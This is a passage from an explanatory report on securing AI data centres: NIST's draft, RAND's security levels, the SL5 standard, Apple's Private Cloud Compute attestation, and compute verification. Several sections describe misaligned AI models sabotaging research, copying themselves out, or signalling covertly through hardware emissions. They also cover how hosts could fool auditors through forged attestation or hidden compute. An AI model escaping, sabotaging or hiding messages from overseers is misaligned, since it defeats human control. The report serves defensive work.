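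In its analysis, the foundation assumes that one organisation owns and uses the whole site, so it does not cover that division of labour. Abilene, where separate companies handle the workload, the chips and the buildings, would be a harder case. The foundation recommends starting from NIST's baseline for high-impact systems and writing an overlay for AI. Until that overlay exists, it advises hosts to isolate their management networks and to protect checkpoint storage as strongly as their most privileged systems.

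### NIST's draft on the computing environment

NIST has begun work that could lead to such an overlay. On 27 July 2026, it published an initial public draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which examines the threats to AI data centres and offers basic recommendations.

Guo and Tomlinson take supercomputers as their model. NIST had already divided those into zones and analysed the threats to them in 2024, before publishing a draft overlay, NIST's *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2025), in May of the following year. The new draft divides an AI data centre into the same four zones:

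- The computing zone contains the accelerators, their memory and the fast networks between them.
- The data storage zone holds training data, models and other files that the workload uses or produces.
- The access zone connects the site to the outside world. It checks users' identities, passes their queries to the right servers and moves data in and out.
- The management zone contains the tools for scheduling jobs, configuring machines, keeping logs and detecting attacks.

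The access zone does much more in an AI data centre than in a supercomputer, because it may serve the public. An attacker can pose as an ordinary customer, send large numbers of queries and use the answers to train a cheaper imitation of the model. A data-centre landlord's door controls would not prevent this. Guo and Tomlinson call for hosts to record queries and responses to detect such attacks.

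The draft covers several ways one tenant inside the building might harm another. Malicious code could break out of its virtual machine, or a tenant could read data that a previous user left in an accelerator's memory. Guo and Tomlinson describe a "trust dilemma" among three parties: users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and the operator wants protection from both groups' code. They count firmware attacks among the most significant threats and treat autonomous AI agents as a possible kind of insider.

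The draft also lists supply-chain attacks. In December 2022, attackers targeted PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, through a malicious dependency called torchtriton. Even without an attacker, defective chips that pass the manufacturer's tests can silently produce wrong answers, corrupting a model in ways that might resemble sabotage.

Guo and Tomlinson also criticise conventional audits for relying on "point-in-time snapshots" of systems that change constantly. They recommend automated logging each time a process touches data, with records that trace data from its arrival to its influence on a model's weights. A report like the one on Telehouse, which describes a single day, would be of little use for tracing data this way. A safety auditor could learn much more about the workload from continuous logs. But the operator would run the logging system, so an auditor who suspected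 the operator would need a way to detect altered or omitted entries.

According to its introduction, the draft does not cover the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling management systems, the supply chain, or personnel, which Guo and Tomlinson leave to a separate initiative. They describe supply-chain attacks and insiders as threats but do not set out supplier checks or staff vetting to address them. The draft would not cover the technician who carried 100 servers out of the hypothetical site.

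A reader could easily miss this because Guo and Tomlinson use "AI data center" to mean only the computing environment. A host that advertised an "AI data centre secured in line with SP 800-239" might have done nothing to secure its building. The draft also contains no set of requirements that an assessor could test a host against. Guo and Tomlinson present it as groundwork for later guidelines, although the law firm Wiley titled its alert about the draft *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

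The facilities work had begun by the summer. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* announced a two-day online workshop whose agenda included facility construction, power, and physical and personnel security. NIST accepted comments on Guo and Tomlinson's draft until 25 September 2026, and there is no sign yet of a final version or of the companion on facilities. If NIST's analysis of supercomputers appeared early in 2024, the draft overlay followed more than a year later, so a similar wait would not be surprising.

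Related documents that have appeared in the meantime do not fill the gap. NIST (2025) is developing overlays for uses such as fine-tuning a predictive model or running AI agents, but these overlays cover software rather than buildings. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued voluntary practices in October for incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls.

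### RAND's five security levels

NIST's draft mentions state-sponsored attackers without specifying how much money or skill a host should prepare for. RAND had addressed that question in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, RAND's researchers mapped 38 distinct ways of attacking an AI developer and estimated how feasible each one was. Their five security levels correspond to increasingly capable attackers:

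- Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs.
- SL2 should stop professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts.
- SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4 should stop routine operations by leading state hacking organisations.
- SL5 should stop the operations to which the most capable of those organisations give top priority.

The last two levels differ mainly in how much effort the attacker makes. A spy agency may give up when its usual methods fail if the model is one of hundreds of targets, but it will spend years developing new methods if it is under orders to obtain that model. The institute, which hosts the SL5 Task Force, says that current best practice at AI developers falls short of SL5.

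### The facility in the SL5 draft

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published version 0.1 of the task force's proposal, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. They assume an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, a budget of up to $1 billion over several years, and access that its government has built up over decades. They intend the standard mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research, whose models a rival state would badly want to steal or sabotage.

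Their draft is a partial overlay on SP 800-53. It covers measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chip designs, and assumes that hosts will add most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. The table below gives examples of how it fills in the blanks in SP 800-53's controls.

| Subject of the control | What the catalogue leaves blank | Value in the SL5 draft |
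|---|---|---|
| Interlocking doors | Where to install them | Every entrance to and exit from a protected area |
| Entry without an escort | Which authorisation a person needs | The highest of five clearance levels |
| Equipment from different makers | Which equipment | Devices that encrypt links between sites, from at least two suppliers |
| Repeat background checks | How often | Every 18 months at the lowest clearance level, every 13 at the highest |
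| Tests of whether data can leak out | How often | No value, so the organisation decides |

The protected areas, called Red Zones, follow Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), which governs rooms where US officials handle some of their most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that also muffles conversation. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them, in which case they must stay shut and block radio and optical signals. Pipes, ducts and power lines may not leave a gap that weakens the barrier.

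Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is in open storage, or within fifteen if it is in approved containers. A hall of running servers would probably count as open storage. The US export conditions, by comparison, allow fifteen minutes for any perimeter breach.

ICD 705 suits an office better than an industrial building. The hypothetical site uses about 14 MW, nearly all of which turns into heat, so large cooling pipes and power cables must cross the barrier. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that AI data centres may need an updated directive. They have not settled how to isolate the power, cooling and fire-suppression systems that several Red Zones share.

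Shielding in the walls keeps electromagnetic signals inside, and special power equipment prevents a spy from inferring the computers' activity from the electricity supply. Staff may not bring in wireless devices. Racks that process the most sensitive models need a second layer of shielding, which must reduce signals by 100 decibels. The corresponding reduction in power is:

10^(100 ÷ 10) = 10,000,000,000

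Only one ten-billionth of the signal's power should therefore escape the rack, and the walls weaken it further. The second layer also guards against the risk that an advanced model varies its hardware's emissions to send a hidden message.

The SL5 draft requires a mantrap of interlocking doors at every entrance, with more than one proof of identity needed to pass. EdgeConneX also has mantraps, but its guards would not have to escort a technician who had entered with valid authorisation. Under the draft, a technician without the highest clearance needs an escort throughout the visit, and someone must record everything the technician does. At least two people with that clearance must be present at all times, so anyone removing 100 servers would have to do so in front of them.

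The strictest rules apply to the weight enclave, an isolated part of the network for machines that handle the protected weights directly, both in training and in answering queries. Each enclave must be in a single building, and its machines may run only code that the organisation has tested and cryptographically signed. Engineers may not write and run code interactively inside it. Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights.

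A wider SL5 network, also cut off from the internet, surrounds the enclaves and lets researchers and AI models run experiments under looser rules. This network may connect several sites. All traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in series, each from a different supplier, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the data.

Data from outside goes first to a separate staging area, where software and human reviewers look for poisoned training data and other attacks on AI models. Thiergart and colleagues admit that no known method reliably detects such content from a sophisticated attacker. The accelerators must check the code they run and keep their memory private from the server that houses them.

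### Capping the outbound data rate

These barriers might all fail, so the SL5 draft also includes hardware at the edge of each weight enclave that physically limits how fast data can leave. The hardware slows every outgoing transfer equally, so it works even if an attack goes undetected. The protection works only if the model is much larger than the data the enclave legitimately has to send.

Suppose that a model's weights take up one terabyte and that the hardware lets out one megabyte per second. A thief who managed to use the entire connection would need:

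1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 1,000,000 bytes per second = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 12 days

Staff could easily miss a leak that lasted only twelve days. At 10 kilobytes per second, the same theft would take about 3.2 years, which would give staff much longer to notice it. By then the model might also be obsolete.

A strict cap also limits honest users. If each user receives 50 tokens (pieces of words) per second and a token takes about four bytes, one user needs about 200 bytes per second. The table uses these assumptions and ignores anything else the enclave might have to send.

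| Outbound cap | Time to copy one terabyte | Users who can receive text at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 12 days | 5,000 |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days | 500 |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3.2 years | 50 |
| 1 kilobyte per second | 32 years | 5 |

A cap of 10 kilobytes would work for a small research team but not for a service with millions of customers, so it suits a company that uses its best model mainly for its own research. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to send less data, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. A protected model could also send only a short plan for an experiment and leave weaker models outside the enclave to carry it out.

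The draft does not specify a number for the cap, so each organisation must choose one based on the size of its model and the threats it expects. The cap may need to be lower than the model's full size suggests, because a thief might accept a rougher copy that stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which would cut the 3.2 years to about 290 days. If four enclaves at different sites held the same model, the thief could also take a quarter from each. Doing both would cut the time to about ten weeks.

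A cap also does little to protect small secrets. RAND notes that algorithmic insights, such as a more efficient training method, can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A page of notes is only a few kilobytes and would get through the strictest cap in the table within seconds. The company has to rely on vetting and physical security to protect such secrets.

The limit would make it especially hard to train a model across several sites. Guo and Tomlinson report that Microsoft connects distant data centres with dedicated optical fibre so that they can work on one model almost in real time. Under the SL5 draft, enclaves may not connect to one another directly, and transfers above the cap must travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might rule out such training altogether. They mention one speculative alternative, in which sites would physically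 deliver updates to one another once a day, and invite others to suggest better ones.

### Self-accreditation and misaligned AI

When US agencies use ICD 705, a government official accredits the room. The SL5 draft gives this role to the organisation's own chief security officer or site security manager, so no outsider has to visit the building, test the doors or measure the shielding. The draft is much more demanding than SOC 2 about what a host should build, but weaker on independent checking, because a SOC 2 report requires an outside accountant.

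A security officer who wants to protect the model has good reason to be strict, but may also have to tell the chief executive that a finished building worth billions of dollars has failed, months before the company needs it. Thiergart and colleagues recognise this problem and list the value of private self-certification among their open questions. The organisation also decides which parts of ICD 705 apply, depending on whether it fears only the theft of weights and keys or sabotage as well, so two hosts could both claim SL5 for quite different buildings.

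The draft counts misaligned AI models, which might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the facility, as an insider threat, but version 0.1 contains no measures specific to them. Thiergart and colleagues expect later versions to address them more directly, and argue that defences against spies already provide much of the necessary protection. That argument is convincing for escape, since a cap on outbound data slows a model trying to copy itself as much as it slows a human thief. It is much less convincing for sabotage, because a model with permission to write research code could insert a subtle error without sending any data out.

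The draft also poses a problem for safety auditors because it treats the AI developer as the party to protect. It restricts which code can run in the enclave, but the developer signs that code, so a company could follow every rule and still train a model that it had promised a government not to train.

### RAND's design for secure inference

A site that only runs inference, answering queries with a trained model, can follow stricter rules than one where researchers keep changing the code. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes purpose-built inference sites meant to reach SL5.

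The design divides the site into separate parts and connects them with data diodes, links that physically allow data to move in only one direction. In a typical diode, an optical fibre has a light source only at the sending end and a detector only at the receiving end. A hacker who took over the sending computer could not receive a reply through that link, whatever software they installed. An inference site still has to take in questions and send out answers, so one-way links alone cannot stop a thief from hiding data in the answers.

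RAND's researchers therefore also rely on formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a program or circuit meets its specification. Such a proof covers every possible input, not just those someone has tested, provided that the specification is right and the factory has built the circuit as designed. Proofs become very difficult for large systems, so the researchers keep the design's features to a minimum and use formal methods for the most important components.

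The approach is unsuitable for most AI services because connectivity is limited, the software is fixed and few people can enter. RAND recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It considers the necessary technology proven and available today but calls for detailed designs and prototypes, so the complete system is still unproven.

Thiergart and colleagues are less optimistic about hardware, and doubt that accelerators with all the protections they require will be available in time. The two positions are compatible, because their draft has to allow for training and experiments as well as inference. Fixed software would also make a developer's claims about its workloads easier to check. If a site's machines could run only one approved inference program, the developer could not switch chips to an undeclared training run. An inspector would still have to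 confirm that nobody could change the program.

### Objections about cost, speed and vetting

Shielded buildings, custom chips and extra guards would cost a great deal, but the SL5 draft does not estimate how much. Keeping two people with the highest clearance on duty around the clock takes 336 hours a week, so the staffing rules alone would require more than eight full-time employees for each protected area, before holidays and illness. These staff would be busy, because every outside technician who came to fix hardware would need an escort, and Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly.

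The rules could also slow research. An engineer who found a bug in the training code would have to write the fix outside the enclave, test it and get it signed. Thiergart and colleagues reply that most work can take place in the wider network, where people may try out code quickly in confined environments. They accept that some of their requirements depart sharply from current practice, and say they would change them in response to good evidence. A company could also postpone much of the inconvenience, because the aim is to prepare sites that could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

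Preparation for SL5 has to start early because chip designers must include the security features before manufacturing, and a finished building is hard to shield. The task force aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, but its draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, so the protection could arrive after the models that need it. The Institute for Security and Technology considers this likely on the current path. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5 sooner.

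Vetting may be the hardest part for a private company, and it matters because an adversary with $1 billion could afford to offer someone a very large bribe. The draft has all staff fill in a long disclosure form based on the one for US security clearances, and those in the most sensitive positions are also interviewed. But the company can check their answers only against sources it may lawfully use as a private firm. State laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely it can monitor employees, and it has no established way to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard.

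The two-person rule makes up for some of this. Suppose that a foreign service has recruited two of a site's 100 cleared employees. If the company picks a random pair for each shift, the chance that it picks those two is:

2/100 × 1/99 = 1/4,950

With three shifts a day, two colluding employees would wait four and a half years on average to be alone together. If employees can arrange their own shifts, the two could be alone within a week. NIST's guidance on two-person approval suggests rotating the duty for this reason. Rotation would also make it riskier for a recruit to find out whether a colleague would collude.

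Thiergart and colleagues say their vetting system is the closest a private company can get to government clearances. They leave open whether it is good enough for SL5, or whether companies would need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws.

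## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: checking hardware and software together

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) runs AI models that are too large for Apple devices. For example, when an iPhone owner asks for a summary of an email, the phone sends the text to PCC servers in a data centre. Before sending a request, the device checks signed evidence about the server's hardware and software, and it sends nothing if the check fails. Apple introduced PCC in 2024 and people use it every day, whereas nobody has yet fully built the protections described in the SL5 draft.

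A server has to read a request to answer it, so Apple cannot encrypt the text all the way from sender to recipient, as it does with iMessage. In *Private Cloud Compute*, its original description of the design, Apple instead promises to use the data only for that request, delete it afterwards and keep it from its own administrators. The servers have no remote login, and only a few preset kinds of log can leave them. Apple supports these privacy promises with evidence about which chips and programs the servers use. A compute host could offer an auditor the same kind of evidence.

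### From the factory to the certificate

Apple starts collecting evidence during manufacturing. Staff inventory each server's components and take high-resolution images of them, then seal the server and activate a tamper switch. Apple can later compare the server with these images to check whether someone has added or swapped a part.

When the servers reach the data centre, several Apple teams examine them again and cross-check data from independent sources, while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple then issues a certificate for keys in each server's Secure Enclave, a separate part of the chip that holds secrets. According to Apple, nobody can copy or extract the keys that decrypt requests. A phone will not send data to a server that lacks a valid certificate.

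Apple pays the accounting firm Ernst & Young to audit this process, and publishes the result as a SOC 3 report, the kind that leaves out the details of the tests. In the report for the year to 30 April, Apple (2026) describes issuing certificates in batches that can include thousands of servers. The signing devices stay offline, and members of three separate Apple teams must take part. A software tool runs five checks on each server, and a server that fails any of them gets no certificate. Staff also confirm that the signing devices have not issued certificates at any other time.

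One corrupt employee would therefore struggle to certify a fake server. But the three teams that must approve a certificate all work for Apple. If the company's leaders wanted to cheat, they could tell staff to create a key on an ordinary computer and certify it as though it belonged to a genuine chip, and phones would accept it. The outside observer and the auditor make this riskier for Apple but not impossible. Apple does publish a new audit report every quarter, each covering the previous twelve months.

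Some of the servers are in space that Apple rents from Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC. Ernst & Young did not examine these landlords' physical security, so its favourable opinion assumes that their controls work. Apple expects the landlords to cancel badges within 24 hours and review access every quarter, and it reads their service-auditor reports once a year. In a 2023 report on its German sites, Digital Realty promised to review access only once a year. Apple does not list the buildings it uses, and Digital Realty may have tightened its rules since then, so this mismatch may not affect Apple's servers. However, someone who read only Apple's report would have no reason to suspect one.

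### One exchange, step by step

The phone's check is a form of remote attestation, the method that could also have exposed dummy servers in a warehouse. Here the exchange has to establish which software the server has started as well as which chip it contains. It typically has five steps:

1. The customer's computer sends the server a new random number, called a challenge.
2. Security hardware in the server supplies a measurement of the software, a short fingerprint that it calculated when the software started. Changing a single character of the program would produce a completely different fingerprint.
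3. The hardware signs the challenge and the measurement with a secret key inside the chip.
4. The customer's computer checks the signature. It then follows a chain of certificates from the chip's key up to the manufacturer's root certificate, which it already trusts.
5. It compares the measurement with a list of approved software and ends the connection if there is no match.

The exchange rules out replayed answers and detects both fake chips, which would lack the certificates, and genuine chips running the wrong program. Prem, a software vendor, also tells customers with AMD processors to confirm that debugging is off, because a debugging tool could let the operator read protected memory, and that the firmware is recent.

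In Apple's version, the phone encrypts each request so that only servers with approved measurements can decrypt it. An impostor who intercepted the request and presented a genuine server's statement would still lack the key to read it.

The phone can check every server that might read its request, whereas a SOC 2 auditor might look at 25 records from a whole year. The phone also doesn't depend on the host for a list of records. But it can check only what a chip can measure and sign, so it can't check whether a guard escorted a visitor.

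### The public log

A fingerprint is useful only if someone outside the company knows which program it belongs to. Apple therefore records the fingerprints of all PCC software in a transparency log, a public list from which it cannot remove entries without detection. It also publishes the programs. Apple first gave some auditors and researchers early access to its research tools, then opened them to everyone with *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. These tools let researchers run a slightly modified version of the server software on a Mac.

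Without the log, Apple could secretly install a program on a few servers to record users' requests. The log is public, and phones would reject the program unless Apple listed it there, where researchers could find it. A government that wanted to know which software a training site used could ask for a similar log, although a developer might insist on showing it only to inspectors.

However, Apple allows itself up to 90 days after listing a program's measurement to publish the program, so a harmful version could be in use for weeks before outside researchers could examine it. The researchers then receive compiled code, which is much harder to read than the source code that programmers write. Apple publishes source code only for some of the parts that matter most to security.

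In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) examined how far the service matches its documentation. They reverse-engineered the software on a Mac and a research iPhone and confirmed that the devices use the published protocol. But researchers cannot rebuild Apple's programs from source and compare the results with the compiled programs Apple ships, so the published source is weak evidence of what those programs do.

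Their experiments also showed that PCC differed from Apple's documents in several ways. PCC uses two kinds of digital token to confirm that a device is authorized without revealing who owns it. A "one-time" token worked for two to five requests. The service also accepted tokens that the researchers had moved from another Mac, although Apple's documentation describes a check that the two kinds of token belong together. Apple's source code includes a check on one token's signature that the live servers appeared to skip.

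The skipped checks concern permission to use the service, so they did not let the researchers read anyone's email. A separate finding, that a server could detect when several requests it processed came from the same device, matters more for privacy. The skipped signature check is the most instructive for an auditor because its code was public but did not run, which shows that an auditor has to know a program's settings as well as its code.

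### What a valid statement leaves open

A valid statement shows that a certified chip started a particular program, but that program may still be harmful, as an experiment on photographs makes clear. Apple uses PCC to process pictures for Apple Reference Image, a feature that provides evidence that a photo came from a real iPhone camera. The server has to decrypt the raw image to process it. Husain and Nguyen (2026) asked in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* whether an approved program could secretly learn from the pictures.

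They built a small model of the system on their own computers, with two versions of the server program. One processed each photo and kept nothing. The other also kept a gradient, the numbers that tell an AI model how to adjust itself after seeing an example. The researchers put both programs on their test system's approved list. Both then passed every check and returned identical files for all 27 photos. From the gradient, which took up about 48 kilobytes, Husain and Nguyen could reconstruct a version of the picture 64 pixels wide and 64 high almost perfectly. An uncompressed colour picture of that size, with four bytes for each value, takes up:

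64 × 64 × 3 × 4 = 49,152 bytes

The second program had therefore kept as much data as the small picture itself contained.

Husain and Nguyen acknowledge that their experiment is not evidence that Apple trains models on customers' photos. Their system modelled the checks that a phone makes and did not reproduce Apple's servers, which lose the keys to their stored data at every restart and restrict what can leave. Researchers could also find the extra code in the published program, but only by reading it, because the phone's check treats everything on the list alike.

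An approved program can also cause harm by accident. Belfiore (2026) reports in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* that Apple paid $150,000 to Drinor Selmanaj, the founder of a security company, for finding a flaw in PCC. A faulty check during start-up let him write files to a server with the highest privileges and divert data related to AI requests to his own machine. Apple's bounty programme worked as intended, since Selmanaj reported the flaw. But until someone finds such a flaw, a vulnerable server can pass the phone's check.

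The measurement also covers only the software present at startup, and a program can do different things later. Apple limits this by preventing its servers from loading new code while they run. But many AI developers use general-purpose software that can run almost any model, so chips at the hypothetical site could train an undeclared model overnight and still report the same approved machine learning library as when they answered queries at noon. The measurement would be much more informative if the approved program could only answer queries with one fixed model.

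A statement also does not show where the chip is. Apple knows where it installed its servers, but the chip's signature would be the same in another building. Each statement covers only the chip that signed it. This is acceptable to a phone's owner, because only the servers that receive a request can misuse it. But a safety auditor needs to know about other chips too, because an undeclared training run could take place on chips from which nobody requested a statement.

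Even one server contains several devices to check. NVIDIA's documentation for a GB200 system describes separate components that each hold a key and sign their own measurements. An auditor therefore needs both a list of the components that should be present and valid signatures from those that respond.

### Nvidia's chips in Google's buildings

Until 2026, PCC ran entirely on Apple's chips. That June, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it would also use Google Cloud, placing the service in another company's data centres for the first time. Apple had developed its new models with Google, using technology behind Gemini, and needed Nvidia accelerators for the most demanding tasks. Apple's own servers remain in use.

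| | Apple's servers | Servers at Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Main hardware | Apple chips | Intel processors, Nvidia accelerators, Google's Titan security chip |
| Buildings | Apple's own and colocation space | Google's |
| Who approves the software | Apple | Apple |
| How Apple tracks the hardware | Certificates after inspection | A ledger that Apple can extend but not rewrite undetected |

The Google servers rely on confidential computing, which runs programs inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor designed to keep code and data from the machine's operator. Intel's version is called TDX. According to Intel's *infrastructure setup*, its signed statement lets a customer confirm that a virtual machine is using TDX and that the protective components are up to date. In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write that Google and Apple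 built open-source software for the host machines, so outsiders can also inspect the layer beneath the protected program.

For any component that could leak users' data, Apple requires evidence from the security hardware of at least two independent vendors, so a flaw in one vendor's keys would not be enough to make a phone accept false evidence. This redundancy gives less protection against physical attack, because a technician with the server on a workbench could reach both vendors' chips.

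Husain and Nguyen point out that users also have to trust more companies and more firmware than before. The protections were not all in place at the start. Apple said it would phase them in over a summer preview period and publish an updated security guide later in the year. The SOC 3 report for the year to April covers a period before the announcement and describes only servers with Apple chips, so it provides no assurance about the servers at Google.

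Nvidia's accelerators cannot yet protect themselves independently. Thiergart and colleagues note that Blackwell, the generation Nvidia supplies for PCC, depends on the host processor's trusted execution environment to isolate its memory and verify its code. If an attacker defeats the Intel host processor's protection, the accelerator's may fail too. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* describes a similar arrangement for Google's own accelerators, in which AMD's processor checks each accelerator's identity before giving it access to protected memory.

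Research designs suggest this dependence is avoidable. Thiergart and colleagues cite one from 2024, Ascend-CC, in which the accelerator controls access to its own memory and does not have to trust the host processor. Its statement covers the sequence of tasks as well as the program at the start. This would also help against attacks that combine several individually approved operations to leak data. Developers could instead allow only fixed blocks of operations that have been verified not to leak data in any combination. They could do that without waiting for a new chip, but it would mean more work each time a model changed.

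### When the attacker can touch the server

Three attacks published in autumn 2025, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, showed that someone with physical access to a server and fairly cheap equipment could defeat the trusted execution environments of Intel and AMD processors. In some cases the researchers obtained the keys that sign attestation statements, so they could make an unprotected machine appear protected. TEE.fail also undermined the attestation evidence for Nvidia's accelerators because these depend on the host processor.

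Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind were outside the threats their products address. The SL5 draft therefore had good reason to list this exclusion as a gap in commercial products. The exclusion is reasonable when a bank rents servers from a large cloud provider, because the provider guards its data centers and would lose its business if it attacked its customers. It is much less reasonable when the owner of the chips is the one under suspicion.

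Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* describes one way to limit physical attacks. Google's designers treat the chip package as the boundary of the protected area and distrust everything outside it, including circuit boards and cables. An attacker would have to get inside the package, which is much harder than connecting equipment to a board. The SL5 draft goes further and requires tamper protection for an accelerator's processing cores and memory.

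None of the three attacks targeted Apple's chips, but Apple assumes that a sufficiently skilled attacker could take data from one of its servers. It inspects the hardware and also tries to make any single server a poor target. A company outside Apple relays each request and hides the user's internet address. The system that selects servers receives no information identifying the user, and the phone encrypts the request so that only a few servers can decrypt it.

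Suppose that Apple had 1,000 identical servers and that each phone encrypted its request for ten, chosen evenly. An attacker who controlled one server could decrypt at most:

10 ÷ 1,000 = 1% of requests

The attacker could not choose whose requests those were, so spying on one politician would require control of a large part of the system.

This defence protects users much better than it protects models. Every server that answers queries must hold the model's weights, or a share of them if several servers divide the work. A thief who wants the model doesn't care whose queries a server receives, so compromising any one server might be enough.

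It also doesn't help a safety auditor who suspects the host. The owner of the hypothetical site's servers could legally keep one in a workshop for a month. If the owner extracted its signing key, they could use the key to sign reports that the server was answering queries with an approved program when its accelerators were actually training something else. The signature would be valid, so the auditor could trust it only after using seals, cameras, guards and entry records to establish that nobody had opened the server. A weakness in the badge system could therefore undermine evidence from a chip whose software has no flaws.

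### Tying a chip to a building

Some developers have responded to the physical attacks by trying to establish which building a processor is in. Proof of Cloud, an industry effort, keeps a registry that links processors' hardware identities to data centres. A customer who receives a signed statement can look up the processor and reject it if it is not in a known facility. This would stop someone from running a compromised server at home and presenting it as part of a professional data centre.

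A related research design, Data Center Execution Assurance, makes part of that check automatic. Many servers contain a second security chip, whose certificate can identify the cloud provider that owns the machine. The customer asks for evidence from both the processor and this chip, and checks that both sets of evidence describe the same machine. An attacker with a stolen processor key would also need matching evidence from a server in the provider's fleet.

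Both approaches move trust from the chip to whoever confirms the location. In Data Center Execution Assurance, the cloud provider issues the certificate, so the customer has to trust the provider to certify only machines in its own data centres. A provider that wanted to deceive an auditor could certify a server in an undeclared hall. A registry is more independent if outsiders visit the building, but a visit cannot show that the server stayed there afterwards. Neither approach would prevent a technician at the confirmed location from attacking the server.

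Apple introduced a ledger of its hardware at Google Cloud to reduce the risk that someone slips a compromised machine into the service through the supply chain. Apple has strong reason to keep the ledger accurate, because Google owns the building and Apple's reputation is at stake. A host that listed its own chips for an inspector would have less reason to be thorough.

In a safety audit, inspectors would have to build the registry themselves. They could record the keys of every chip they were shown at the hypothetical site, using the same offline test as in the warehouse, and seal each server's case. If 9,400 of the 10,000 registered chips later responded to a remote check quickly enough to show they were nearby, inspectors would know which 600 to look for on their next visit. A broken seal would give them reason to doubt statements from the chips in that server. To find chips that the host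 had never shown them, inspectors would need purchase records, power readings or the right to enter every room.

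## Proposals for verifying what the chips computed

Inspectors could register all 10,000 chips at the hypothetical site and receive a timely response from each one to a remote check, yet still not know whether the chips were used overnight to answer queries or to train a model. A signed software measurement would show this only if the approved program could perform just one of those tasks. Researchers have therefore proposed checking the computation itself, using logs, electricity meters or repeated calculations. Most of these methods exist only as designs or laboratory tests, often on a single chip.

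### What a host knows about a tenant's job

A cloud provider rents machines to tenants, who decide what to run on them. Contracts commonly forbid the provider from inspecting what tenants run, and encryption increasingly prevents it. The provider still collects several kinds of records for its own purposes.

| Record | What the host learns | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | Who paid, and for how many chip-hours | What they ran, and for whom |
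| Power | How hard the chips worked | Which program kept them busy |
| Network traffic | How much data moved, and between which machines | The content |
| Storage | The size and timing of saved files | Whether a large file is a model or something else |

Together these records can support a good guess about what the chips computed. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data in step, and the run saves a very large file every few hours, whereas a chatbot sends small replies to many addresses. But a climate simulation also exchanges data in step and saves its state regularly.

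Scher and Thiergart (2025) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that verifiers can't rely on training using more precise numbers than inference, because developers have already trained large models with 8-bit numbers. Watching the weights in memory would be more direct, since training keeps changing them and inference doesn't, but a host can't see them on a tenant's machine. Scher and Thiergart also warn that a cloud provider's many customers could all be working for one organisation that has split a job between them.

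### A compute account

Chip-hours are the easiest of these records to turn into an estimate of computation. An auditor multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilisation (the share of that peak they achieve) and the running time. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. For 100,000 of them at 40% utilisation over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the total is:

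100,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

If the developer diverted 5% of this compute to another model, that model would receive about 1.5 × 10^25 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer would need to divert only 5,000 of the chips for the full period, or the whole site for 72 minutes a day. The hypothetical site is too small to reach that threshold quickly. If its chips were H100s, training on 4,000 of them for eight hours a night would take about 220 nights to reach 10^25 operations.

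An auditor who knew the size of the declared run exactly could still miss the diversion. With 5% of the chip time gone, the declared run gets 95% of the expected operations, which looks like slightly lower utilisation across the whole site:

0.95 × 40% = 38%

Failed chips, slow network links and restarts can easily lower an honest developer's utilisation by two percentage points. At this scale, each point equals 7.7 × 10^24 operations, so an auditor would need to know the achievable utilisation to within about one point to rule out a hidden run of 10^25 operations.

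An electricity meter provides a separate check. At the ratio of power to chips reported for Colossus 1, the 100,000 chips would need about 136 MW, and over 90 days they would use:

136 MW × 2,160 hours ≈ 294,000 megawatt-hours

If the meter showed half the power expected for the 5,000 declared chips, the host could not have kept them all busy. If it showed 7 MW more than expected, the host might have another 5,000 chips in an undeclared hall. But the chips draw much the same power whichever model they train, so a meter reading can limit estimates of how much computing the host did but can't show what it was for.

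The limit is also loose, because operations vary in how much energy they need. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on Nvidia's older A100 chip. The cost ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, mostly depending on the number format. Even among 16-bit operations it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors than multiplying other numbers. A dishonest operator could therefore run cheap operations, let the auditor assume they were expensive ones, and spend the difference on hidden work in 8-bit numbers, at 0.51 picojoules each:

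(2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.1

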